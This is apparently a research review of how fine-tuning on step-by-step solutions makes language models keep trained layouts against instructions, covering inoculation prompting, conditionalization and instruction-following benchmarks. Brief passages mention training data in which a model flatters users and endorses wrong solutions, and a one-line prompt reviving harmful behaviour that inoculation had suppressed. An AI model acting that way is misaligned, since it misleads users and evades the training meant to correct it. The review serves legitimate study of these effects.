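*ALERT* found something similar in OPT, an older family of models. It fine-tuned two sizes of OPT on ten reasoning datasets, once with bare answers and once with explanations, and tested them with five prompt templates. It then counted how often each model followed the pattern of the solved examples in its prompt, such as an answer followed by "because" and a reason. The original OPT and the version trained on explanations followed the pattern consistently, but the version trained on bare answers followed it poorly. Both kinds of fine-tuning made scores depend more on the template, though the increase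 was smaller with explanations.

*ALERT* offers further but weaker evidence that models memorise templates. When prompted with the only template that neither requested nor demonstrated explanations, even the models trained on explanations often gave none. *ALERT* suggests they may have overfitted to the template, but a model that simply copied the examples in its prompt would also have left out explanations.

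Chain-of-thought reasoning helped the models adapt to changes in the names of moves or the pattern of an answer. These results don't mean that it also prevents "Step X" headings, because in a dataset of numbered solutions, the reasoning itself is written in the fixed format.

Lin and colleagues also tried penalizing the fine-tuned model for moving away from the original model, but this worked less well than varying the prompts and lost more accuracy under the training instructions. With the strongest penalty on parameter changes, Llama scored between 48% and 67% on the renamed moves, but its accuracy on the original moves dropped to 77%. On General Points, the same penalty cut Llama's accuracy under the training rules from 71% to 15%. A strong penalty on changes to the output probabilities left Qwen at or near zero on renamed moves.

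Neither game tests layout. The new rules changed the correct answer, so a model that ignored them got the answer wrong, whereas a solution with unwanted headings is still correct. Every prompt also required the same layout, with the thoughts and answer between tags and no extra text. The "diverse" training data therefore never varied in layout, which is what matters for "Step X".

### A test for layout

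A similar experiment could measure format overfitting directly. It would give the model a few hundred problems it hasn't seen in training, each with an instruction that conflicts with the trained layout, such as "answer in one sentence" or "write a single paragraph without headings". It would also give the model the same problems without the instruction, to show its default layout.

A program can then remove the reasoning trace, if there is one, and look in the final response for lines that begin with "Step", a number and a colon. It should ignore bold type and other markup. It should also check that the response follows the rest of the request, because a model could drop the headings and still write four paragraphs that begin "First", "Second" and so on.

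The program needs to score the answer separately from its format. A correct answer under unwanted headings corresponds to success in a fake environment, because the model has solved the problem but kept its old format. A wrong answer in the requested format is a different fault, which varied instructions might not fix.

All of these tests also have to be run on the model before fine-tuning. If 4% of its responses to contrary instructions have headings, and 60% do after fine-tuning, training accounts for the 56-percentage-point increase. Repeating the tests at several checkpoints would show when the change happens, which matters because the Sokoban models lost validity while they still played the original game well.

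The habit may merely outweigh the instruction, as in the log-odds example, or the model may have come to treat the instruction as irrelevant, as in the frozen-prompt hypothesis. Comparing the probability of "Step" as the first token with and without the instruction, before and after fine-tuning, would show which is closer to the truth. If the model has come to treat the instruction as irrelevant, the instruction's effect on the log-odds of "Step" should shrink towards zero. The success rates from the two games can't settle this, because they measure only the model's final output.

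### What a few contrary examples add to the loss

The log-odds example also shows why a small number of contrary instructions could have a large effect. At the end of training, the model opened with "Step" 88% of the time even though the prompt asked for a single sentence, so all other openings together had a probability of about 12%. Now suppose that 5% of the training examples carry such an instruction and a response that obeys it. The loss on the first token of each of these responses is at least

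$$-\ln(0.119) \approx 2.13,$$

and averaged over the whole dataset this adds $0.05 \times 2.13 \approx 0.11$. In the other 95% of examples, the model already predicts "Step" with a probability of 99.9%, and the loss left on that token is about 0.0009. The few contrary examples therefore contribute over 100 times as much as all the others at this position. Their pull on the log-odds is about 50 times as strong.

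Training can either make headings less likely by the same amount with and without the instruction, or strengthen the instruction's effect. The first option works best when it lowers both log-odds by about 2.9. The average loss is then 0.033, and the model still writes headings in 30% of the cases where the user objects. With the second option, if the instruction lowered the log-odds by 14 instead of 5, the model would be right 99.9% of the time with or without it, and the loss would fall to about 0.001.

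The loss is therefore lower for a model whose layout depends on the request. This would not be true if the developer added responses without headings but no instructions asking for them, because nothing in the prompt would indicate which layout to use.

The calculation doesn't show how widely a model will apply what it learned. If all the contrary examples use the phrase "in one sentence", a model could reach the same low loss by reacting to that phrase alone. This is the reason for prompt diversity, which means varying the instructions and matching each response to its instruction. Lin and colleagues used new words in every example, so reacting to a few familiar phrases would not have been enough.

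### Naming the format in the training prompt

Some developers have thousands of solutions with headings and no easy way to get others. With inoculation prompting, they can keep these responses and change only the prompts. They add an explicit request for the unwanted trait, here the headings, to the training prompts and leave it out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), using traits close to format. They rewrote solutions to school mathematics problems in Spanish, all in capital letters, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them and then gave it general chat prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both traits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English but often still in capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

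Inoculation also worked on a dataset in which half the solutions were in Spanish and half in French. Without it, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When a request for Spanish was added to only the Spanish half of the training data, the trained model reliably answered in French.

The mechanism is probably the same as in ProMoT, except that ordinary words replace the trained soft prompt. The request already makes Spanish probable, so training does less to make the model write Spanish in general.

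An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob", then fine-tuned it on German responses. When the fine-tuning prompt was neutral, the model answered in German even after "You are Bob". When the fine-tuning prompt was "You are Alice", the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, so that the name Alice had no link to German, the Alice prompt no longer prevented German from spreading to other prompts.

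In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied how to word the prompt. Their rule of thumb is to pick the prompt that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation between that strength and the later benefit ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, a base model ignored the prompts, so the rule gave no guidance. The rule should be easy to apply to numbered headings, because most chat models will write them on request and a program can count them.

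The exact wording of the training prompt still mattered a great deal. In one setting, the training data showed a model praising the user and confirming the user's solutions, and the aim was to keep the trained model from agreeing with wrong ones. The training prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Training prompts that asked for praise made the model praise less, but most did not stop it from agreeing with mistakes. So if a training prompt mentions only headings, the model may still learn the rest of the teacher's layout.

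Inoculation can also make a model worse at following instructions. Wichers and colleagues applied it to data that didn't contain the unwanted behaviour and tested the models with IFEval. The score didn't change for a model trained on code, but it fell for one trained on Reddit replies. In two settings, preliminary runs suggested that inoculation's protection weakens with longer training. The team suspects that training overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt, which is what the frozen-prompt account would predict for a request that never changes.

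### Fixed prompts as triggers

A fixed training prompt can have another effect, which at first seems to contradict the Sokoban results. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) show that a model may tie everything it learns to a prompt that accompanies every training example, which they call conditionalization. When that prompt is removed, both wanted and unwanted traits weaken.

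In one experiment, the training responses were in French, the wanted trait, and in capitals, the unwanted one. A single fixed inoculation prompt suppressed the capitals but nearly eliminated the French too. Rewording the prompt in many ways brought the French back and kept the capitals down. In most of the other setups, however, rewording also brought back part of the unwanted trait. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) likewise found that a smaller set of inoculation prompts gives better protection, so varying the prompt seems to weaken its protection against the unwanted trait.

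Even irrelevant sentences, such as a remark that honey never spoils, sometimes suppressed what the model had learned. Riché and Warncke conclude that part of the benefit of inoculation comes from the difference between the prompts in training and in use. The size of that part is uncertain, partly because they ran each condition only once. Wichers and colleagues also found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than relevant ones. In the Spanish-and-capitals setup, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread further.

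The habit persisted when Lin and colleagues changed a prompt that had been fixed during training, but disappeared when Riché and Warncke removed one. The amount of change may explain the difference. The Sokoban tests altered a few names in a long prompt and kept the rest, including the description of the game. Riché and Warncke removed the entire sentence that had marked the training examples. A user who adds "in one sentence, please" to a math problem changes very little, particularly if the training prompts contained only problems. That case seems closer to Sokoban, so the headings would probably stay.

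### Requests that bring the trait back

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that a trait suppressed by inoculation can return when a prompt negates the training prompt, copies its structure or shares its keywords. This is a particular problem for headings. They credit Dubiński and colleagues with reporting the problem earlier. In a related case, Tan and colleagues had found that a one-line prompt about code security brought back harmful behaviour that inoculation had suppressed.

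If a developer trains a model with the prompt "Head each paragraph 'Step 1:', 'Step 2:' and so on", a user who dislikes the result will probably write "Don't use 'Step 1:' headings". That request negates the training prompt but repeats its most distinctive words, so the model could produce the headings when asked not to, even if it leaves them out when nobody mentions them. A request for "one sentence" shares fewer words with the training prompt and might be safer. No experiment here used headings, but a layout test should include both kinds of request.

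Riché and colleagues proposed replacing the prompt with a LoRA adapter. They train the adapter on the unwanted trait alone, attach it while the model learns the task, and then discard it. This led to fewer and much weaker surprises of this kind, although the simplest version kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. The adapter's main advantage is for traits that a prompt can't produce, and a prompt can produce numbered headings.

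A more direct fix is to include training examples that show the model how to respond when the prompt doesn't ask for the unwanted trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) assume that 5% of the training responses are clean, meaning they have the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They give the clean examples varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, including some that explicitly forbid it. All the other examples keep the inoculation prompt, which does ask for it. In a dataset of worked solutions, the equivalent of a clean response to a prompt that forbids the trait would be an instruction not to use the step-by-step layout, paired with a response that complies.

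The team tried this on six combinations of model and traits, one of which paired French with unwanted capitals. In every combination, when prompts didn't request the unwanted trait, the models showed it less often than models trained with plain inoculation. This was also true for kinds of prompt that weren't in training. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait.

These results don't exactly confirm the 5% calculation, because the main version repeated the clean examples until they made up 25% of the training data. In a separate comparison without the repetition, giving the clean 5% an ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt reduced the unwanted trait on average, and varied prompts reduced it further. When the trait was poetic style, however, the single ordinary prompt left more of it than plain inoculation did, though varied prompts still worked better than the single one.

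They also found that mistakes in the clean set did much more harm than mistakes in the rest of the data. Responses with the unwanted trait under the varied prompts made the trait substantially more common, while clean responses under the inoculation prompt had little effect. If the trait is the use of headings, a developer building such a dataset can catch nearly all of the harmful mistakes with a program that rejects any supposedly compliant response containing a heading.

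The clean responses must also show the skill the developer wants to keep. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues used clean responses that were neither in French nor in capitals, the model hardly learned to answer in French. By analogy, the responses to contrary instructions should contain sound mathematics in another format, such as a full solution in prose. If they all gave only a final number, the model might learn to work carefully only when it uses headings.

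### Tying a format to a flag

A developer can give the format its own switch instead of relying on requests in ordinary language. In Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, a short flag in the prompt turns the reasoning trace on or off. Its developers trained it on responses with and without a trace. The switch controls only the trace, so the final response could still contain headings with either setting.

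Puerto, Chubakov and colleagues (2024) used something closer to a layout flag in *Fine-Tuning on Diverse Reasoning Chains Drives Within-Inference CoT Refinement in LLMs*. Each prompt had a field for the number of solutions, and the response contained that many chains of thought under numbered labels, followed by a final answer. The number varied between one and four in training, so the model had to take it from the prompt. They trained a second set of models on the same chains one at a time, without the field.

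The flexible format did not appear to reduce accuracy. Llama-2 7B averaged 59.3 when trained on single chains. The version with the field scored 61.3 when asked for one chain and 62.5 when asked for two, with no further gain from three or four. The other three models in that comparison showed the same slight rise from one chain to two. These accuracy scores give little evidence of how reliably the models wrote the requested number of chains.

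Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested how precisely a model can learn such a switch. They tied the unwanted trait to a password in the prompt and included examples without the trait that had a wrong password or none. After training, even the most effective wrong or altered password produced much less of the trait than the correct one. The contrast in the training data probably matters, since a password that appeared in every example would be just another part of the prompt that never changed.

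To teach a model when to use "Step X" headings, a developer could add "layout: steps" or "layout: prose" to each training prompt and pair it with a response in that layout. This would suit programs, which can set the field correctly every time. But people are more likely to write "please just give me one sentence", and a model that has learned only the field may still answer them in numbered steps. Some training prompts would therefore have to express the choice in ordinary words.

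## How much of the benefit of step-by-step training comes from its form

Training on solutions written out in steps raises a model's scores on reasoning tests. Much of this gain seems to come from the form of the solutions, because it remains when the mathematics in them is wrong. If the layout a model keeps when told to write otherwise is also what helps, a developer who varies it in the training data may lose part of the gain.

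The risk depends on which part of the form produces the benefit. Layout means the surface features that an editor could change without understanding the mathematics, such as headings, numbering, tags and stock phrases. Procedure means the solver's steps and their order: splitting a problem into parts, deriving each result from earlier ones, checking, and backtracking from a dead end. The instruction "Don't use numbered headings" restricts only the layout, while "Answer in one sentence" also restricts the procedure, unless the model can carry it out in a separate reasoning trace.

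Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, print a solution that has plenty of layout but lacks a working procedure. The problem asks for how many integers $n$ the expression

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(n^2)-(\log n)^2}{\log n-3}}$$

is a real number, with logarithms to base 10. The solution has six numbered headings. Under the first it assumes that the denominator must be positive, so $n$ must exceed 1,000. Under the fourth it concludes that $n$ lies between 1 and 100. Under the fifth it notes the contradiction, drops the first condition and goes on to answer 100. A solver who backtracked would have noticed that the numerator and denominator can both be negative, which leads to the correct answer, 901. A longer response to the same problem begins in plain prose without numbered headings, and examines the sign of each factor.

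### Ten worked solutions

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Emperor's New Reasoning* that small models gain from SFT on worked solutions mostly by learning the format. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model already strong in mathematics, on just ten solutions for each test, for 20 passes. Its average over five mathematics tests rose from 37.8% to 64.0%, close to the 66.7% that Guan and colleagues had reported for a much more elaborate method.

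A model can't learn much mathematics from ten solutions. To find out what it learned from these, the team damaged them in various ways and trained the model again. The last column below gives the share of the original gain that remained.

| Ten training examples | Average score | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8% | |
| Correct solutions | 64.0% | 100% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6% | 94% |
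| Steps in shuffled order | 52.4% | 56% |
| Garbled characters | 51.6% | 53% |
| Reasoning paired with a mismatched solution | 46.7% | 34% |
| Final answers only | 8.3% | none |

Yang and colleagues conclude that format matters more than content, but they define format as the step-by-step solution procedure, so their result covers both layout and procedure. Training on shuffled steps keeps the layout but loses nearly half the gain, and training on mismatched pairs loses two thirds. Layout can't account for the lost gain. It may not account for all of the remaining gain, since even the damaged examples teach the model to write out its working before it answers.

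The model in the bottom row replies with only the answer, so it has no written intermediate results to build on, and it scored far below the base model. This is evidence that writing out the working helps, but the working could equally be unnumbered prose.

Part of the gain could also come from the student formatting its answers so that the scoring program can find them more easily. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) measured this effect for another student model on olympiad problems. Training raised accuracy from 40% to 76.5% when only answers inside the required tags counted, and from 46% to 77% when answers without tags were also accepted. Learning to use the tags therefore accounted for about a seventh of the apparent gain.

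Training on more than ten examples from each subset of the data did not help Yang and colleagues' model. Its average on four of the tests was 62.4% with two examples per subset and 65.3% with ten, but never exceeded 64.2% with 25 to 2,500. They suggest that the model quickly learned the format and had little else to gain from more solutions.

This plateau may not hold for models that know less mathematics. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on up to 7,500 school mathematics problems and had GPT-4o sort the wrong responses by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. They also compared a model trained on 1,000 mathematics examples with one trained on 1,000 general chat examples. The mathematics model gave 46.5% correct answers and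 the chat model 14.7%, yet GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the chat model's responses 84.4% of the time, apparently because it rewarded style over correctness.

Yang and colleagues' results for other models also suggest that the format mainly brings out skills a model already has. Training on ten solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score over six tests from 24.1% to 46.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 3.6% to 11.2% and DeepSeek-Math-7B's from 9.9% to 10.2%. They explain the small gains of the largest models by earlier exposure to similar material. That explanation doesn't fit Llama-3.1-70B, which rose only from 15.0% to 16.7%, while its official instruction-tuned version scored 41.1%. They used LoRA to train models above 7 billion parameters, which may also have affected the result.

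The source of the solutions also mattered, so being written in steps was not enough to make a solution useful. Ten correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 lowered the six-test average of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 34.5% to 31.2%, whereas solutions from the model's own instruction-tuned version raised it to 57.3%. Yang and colleagues suspect that R1's long, wordy solutions suit small models badly. Weaker models also tend to copy verbosity.

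All this damage was to training examples. Huang and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, altered test problems instead and found that harder variants of familiar problems lowered accuracy by 16.5% for o1-mini and 12.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. These drops suggest that models rely partly on familiar patterns, but they don't show that SFT on a fixed format is the cause, because the companies have not published those models' training data.

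### Damaged content and damaged order in long traces

Li and colleagues studied much longer reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, and its score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and from 48.9% to 57.0% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. LoRA worked about as well as full fine-tuning, which suggests that the model didn't need much new knowledge.

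To find out what made the traces useful, the team altered the content or order of the reasoning in a smaller set of 4,618 correct traces from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. In the experiments on order, they left the solution after the reasoning unchanged. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
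| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| "Wait" and similar keywords removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All reasoning steps taken from other traces | 44.5% |

The paper reports an average of 56.7% for the starting model, but the model's four scores average 54.2%. Differences of a point or two mean little. Removing a fifth of the keywords gave 62.3%, slightly lower than the score from removing all of them.

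In the paper's subtitle, which says that structure matters and content doesn't, "structure" means the logical order of the reasoning. The keyword experiment separates this order from surface wording. Without words such as "wait", the traces still showed the model how to reconsider a result, and most of the gain remained. When a model was trained on shuffled traces, over 92% of its responses began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. It had learned the words used in backtracking but not the procedure, and its score was barely higher than before training.

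The deletion result is the closest to the "Step X" case. After the deletion, the examples were still correct step-by-step solutions, yet training on them left the model worse than before. Training on short solutions from NuminaMath, a public dataset, also lowered the score on MATH500, from 84.8% to 70.4%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already present solutions reliably, while Yang and colleagues' model was a base model that had not yet learned to, which is probably why similar material had helped it.

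Deleting steps also shortens the training examples, which could explain part of the drop in score. But the score fell even further when the steps were replaced with coherent ones from other traces, which roughly preserves the length. The long traces evidently helped because each step followed from the ones before it.

### Wrong answers and repeated problems

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested how much it matters whether the training solutions are correct. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, which gave 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. They then trained separate models on the two sets. On mathematics tests, models trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and kept 94.7% of the gain from training.

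Training on wrong solutions may help because many of them contain a single slip in otherwise sound reasoning. The models also did not simply memorise the wrong answers. After training on wrong solutions, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from about 13% to 34.6% on those same problems, compared with 36.4% after training on correct solutions. But the wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, since models get those wrong more often, and harder problems may be more instructive.

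Yu and colleagues then varied the number of different problems while keeping the amount of data roughly constant. Sampling 500 problems 128 times each worked about as well as sampling 16,000 problems four times each. They call the number of problems "prompt diversity", but this is separate from the variety of instructions, so the result is not evidence against varying the instructions. It may even make varying them easier, because if 500 problems are enough, a developer could write out each one in many layouts instead of collecting thousands more.

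In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained models only on problems the models could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. The gains were close to those from a random set of 3,000 problems. They conclude that models mainly learn to organise knowledge they already have. Most of the gain is therefore unlikely to come from new facts, but the experiments don't show how much comes from layout and how much from procedure. The same model wrote all the solutions in each comparison, so layout and procedure stayed much the same.

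Their experiments with another loss function are more informative on this point. This loss, $-p$, has the same effect as the DFT weighting mentioned earlier, and the standard gradient is $1/p$ times as large:

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta(-p).$$

The standard loss and $-p$ have almost the same effect on a heading that the model already predicts with a probability near 1. For an unexpected change of direction with a probability of 0.01, the standard loss's gradient is 100 times as large. $-p$ did better than the standard loss on short solutions but much worse on traces averaging 9,062 tokens, where two of the models trained with it wrote over 20,000 tokens on average, compared with about 14,000 and 13,000 under the standard loss. Yu and colleagues suggest that these models had not properly learned the difficult transitions, including when to stop. A reweighting method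 that favours tokens the model already finds likely could therefore preserve the layout while weakening the procedure.

### The same problems solved by two teachers

A student can also pick up a bad procedure. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* compared traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on the same set of about 500,000 problems, keeping only traces with correct answers. The training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the R1 traces and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces, yet all four student models did better with gpt-oss as the teacher. Over five tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 62.7% with gpt-oss and 57.4% with R1, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.5% with gpt-oss and 29.5% with R1. Neither training longer nor allowing longer responses closed the gap.

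The researchers had another model label each step in the traces. R1 proposed a new approach in 33.3% of its steps and gpt-oss in 22.5%. After proposing one new approach, R1 proposed another in the next step 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. The student models learned these patterns, and those trained on R1 traces sometimes returned to ideas they had already abandoned.

The two teachers also differ in vocabulary and length, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of procedure. A second experiment used only the R1 traces and tested Qwen2.5-7B with a limit of 96,000 output tokens. Removing the tenth of the traces with the highest share of steps containing words like "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" raised the model's average score from 54.9% to 58.5%. Removing the tenth with the lowest share lowered the score slightly, to 54.5%. Removing the longest fifth instead lowered it to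 48.4%, so the benefit didn't come from shorter training examples.

Li and colleagues had found that deleting such words from traces achieved little. Both findings can hold if the words are a sign of frequent branching, because removing whole traces would then change the procedure, while removing only the words would not. The comparison also shows that low training loss is a poor guide to a dataset's value, since R1's lower average loss came largely from its higher share of easy, routine tokens.

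### A one-step puzzle with a two-step answer

The letter puzzles in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* show how a model can copy the number of steps it was trained on. In these puzzles, F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. A training example might give the letters APPL and the instruction to apply F1 twice. The reasoning includes the intermediate result, NCCY, and the answer is APPL again, because two shifts of 13 go once around the alphabet.

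The researchers then gave a model trained on such examples the letters AABD and asked it to apply F1 only once. The correct answer is NNOQ. The model wrote NOAZNNOQ, another F1, an answer marker, and finally AABD. The last four letters of NOAZNNOQ are the correct answer, so the model had apparently worked it out. But it then applied F1 again, as in every training example, and ended up with the original letters. The researchers interpret the extra letters, NOAZ, as padding to reach the two-step length.

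In the main experiments, the researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch. Because they created all the data, they could be sure that a model had never seen a one-step example and could trace the failure to that gap. This is rarely possible with large commercial models. Models trained on a mixture of one-step and two-step examples could solve one-step puzzles too, although their accuracy on two-step puzzles fell as the share of one-step examples grew.

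A puzzle like this can show that training on a single length is enough to cause the failure, but it can't show how often a large model would fail in ordinary use. F1 has no meaning outside the puzzle, but a large model has seen many one-sentence answers in pretraining.

The researchers fine-tuned two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the puzzles. Both solved all of the two-step puzzles and none of the one-step puzzles. But they were trained on about three million examples of a single task (24,000 updates of 128 examples each), which is far more uniform than most collections of worked solutions. When the researchers corrupted 5% of the test input, accuracy on two-step puzzles fell from 100% to 32% for LLaMA3-8B and to 10% for Qwen3-14B. A missing letter in such a short string removes part of the problem, so this result is weak evidence of how the models would handle a reworded request.

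### Changing the layout without losing the procedure

None of these experiments compared the results of training on the same reasoning in different layouts. Li and colleagues came closest by removing keywords, which erased 3.3 of the 12.1 points gained in training. *Shape of Thought* (2025) paraphrased human solutions to resemble the student model's own writing, and students trained on the paraphrases were more accurate than those trained on the originals. Both results suggest that wording can change without much harm, though neither experiment tested headings.

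Developers can rewrite existing traces on a large scale. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) split free-form reasoning wherever words like "Wait" or "Hmm" marked a decision, put tags around each part and had a larger model add a short summary of each part's outcome. The original attempts stay in the text, including the mistakes and second thoughts. A developer could use a similar method to produce numbered and unnumbered versions of the same solution.

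Numbering also changes readily with training. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) trained several models on medical reasoning from one teacher. The share of responses with explicitly numbered steps fell from 68.2% to 11.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22.2% to 11.2% for Qwen3-8B. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 2.6% to 13.4%. The quality of Llama's and Qwen's steps also declined, even though their final answers improved. The experiment doesn't show whether the drop in numbering was connected to the decline in step quality.

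Some layouts may still affect the procedure, as the empty reasoning blocks in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* did. The chemistry student model that Aneesh and colleagues trained on texts with fixed headings also rarely backtracked, though the headings may not be the cause. A prompt that requires one line per step and nothing after the final answer leaves the model little room to correct a mistake.

It therefore seems safer to let the teacher solve each problem freely and change the layout afterwards than to make it reason inside a strict template. One-sentence answers need more care because, in a model without a separate reasoning trace, they remove the written working along with the headings. Training on only final answers reduced Yang and colleagues' model to 8.3%.

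## Measured changes in instruction following after training on reasoning

No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a model on solutions with "Step X" headings and then counted how often it still writes the headings when instructed not to. The available evidence concerns instruction following in general. Researchers compare a model's scores on tests such as IFEval before and after training it on worked solutions or reasoning traces. Some studies find that the scores fall and others do not, and these scores can fail to reflect a problem with headings.

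### How close the experiments come to "Step X"

Each half of the missing experiment has been done separately. To get a consistent style, *Dual-Track CoT* (2026) puts GSM8K solutions into a rigid template, with earlier steps labeled "STEP 1:" and "STEP 2:", and trains a small model to write the next step.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models with instructions that go against the conventions of their training. One prompt asks for the steps of planning a week's trip but forbids a list or segmented form, and Claude 4 Opus divided its answer into segments anyway. This is similar to a model using "Step X" headings after a user has told it not to. But the example comes from a selection of errors, so it doesn't show how often this happens, and nobody outside Anthropic can trace the behaviour to particular training data.

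Many people believe that training on one format causes this problem. Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) write in *FMBench* that such training often overfits to details like punctuation and the order of fields, and that models then do worse on formats they haven't seen. They say this about earlier work, though, and their own experiments don't measure it.

The closest controlled measurement concerns language, which is also part of a text's format. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals from English descriptions, then tested them on descriptions in other languages and asked for answers in the same language. After training, the share of answers in the right language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%, while the average error of the estimates for these meals fell from 85.6 to 59.6. The models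 kept the skill but rarely answered in the requested language, which is format overfitting as defined here.

The fine-tuned models also used the trained format where it made no sense. One replied to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. The original models recognized 98.8% of unrelated prompts as having nothing to do with food, while the fine-tuned models recognized 22.6%. Answers that give nutritional values can vary much less than worked solutions, so training on reasoning could have a weaker effect on headings.

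### MathIF and its training experiments

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a test that attaches instructions to mathematics problems. Its 420 problems range from school exercises to olympiad questions. Each carries one, two or three constraints from a list of 15 that a program can check, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase.

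Let $n$ be the number of constraints in a prompt, and let $I(C_i)$ be 1 if the response satisfies constraint $C_i$ and 0 otherwise. Fu and colleagues compute a hard and a soft accuracy:

$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} I(C_i), \qquad \mathrm{SAcc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(C_i).$$

A response that satisfies two of three constraints has a hard accuracy of 0 and a soft accuracy of 0.67. The correctness of the mathematical answer is scored separately. Of the 23 reasoning models in the original comparison, Qwen3-14B had the highest hard accuracy, at 50.7%.

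The team used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train four Qwen2.5 models on 18,000 reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, after discarding traces with wrong answers or more than 8,192 tokens. They also tried reinforcement learning (RL), both after SFT and in place of it. In one version of RL, the model earned a small extra reward for putting markers around its reasoning. The table gives hard accuracy in percent.

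| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone | RL with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 7.86 | 7.62 | 10.48 | 14.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 9.52 | 10.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 8.09 | 8.57 | 7.85 | 7.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 7.86 | 7.14 | 8.33 | 7.62 |

SFT lowered every model's score, but only one drop is large. Qwen2.5-7B satisfied all the constraints on 67 prompts before SFT and on 33 after. The other three models lost between six and nine prompts each. The standard error of such a difference is roughly eight prompts, so any one of these smaller drops could be due to chance.

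The low starting points also limit what the experiment can show, because the scores of three of the models may have had little room to fall. All four models ended at 33 or 34 prompts after SFT, which may be close to the score a model would get by ignoring the instructions. Such responses would still satisfy some constraints by chance, such as a minimum length or a ban on a word that was unlikely to appear anyway.

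For Qwen2.5-7B, RL alone reduced instruction following less than SFT did, and the format reward removed most of the remaining loss. RL after SFT did not restore the instruction-following score, although it raised the model's average on five mathematics tests from 23.1% to 32.8%. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT also lowered the mathematics average, from 18.9% to 14.4%, which doesn't fit well with the trade-off Fu and colleagues see between reasoning and instruction following. They also suspect that long reasoning weakens the effect of an instruction, which would be a separate cause from a learned format.

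### Losses in models that already follow instructions

Models already trained to follow instructions have more of that ability to lose. Fu and colleagues compared three such models with reasoning models that other developers had made from them. On IFEval, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90.4%, and the version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.7%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 81.0%, and s1-32B, the reasoning model made from it, scored 58.0%. In the third pair, both programming models, the original scored 80.0% and the reasoning model scored 57.1%.

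Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in eight popular models from Hugging Face that had gone through SFT on English mathematical reasoning. These models averaged 56.0% on AIME 2024, against 11.3% for their parent models. But they averaged only 52.7% on IFEval, against 71.3% for the parents, and their hard accuracy on MathIF was 21.3%, against 50.1%. A floor in the test can't explain the low MathIF score, since the parents scored well above it. However, the eight models differ in their data and training schedules, so the comparison can't show which feature of the training is responsible.

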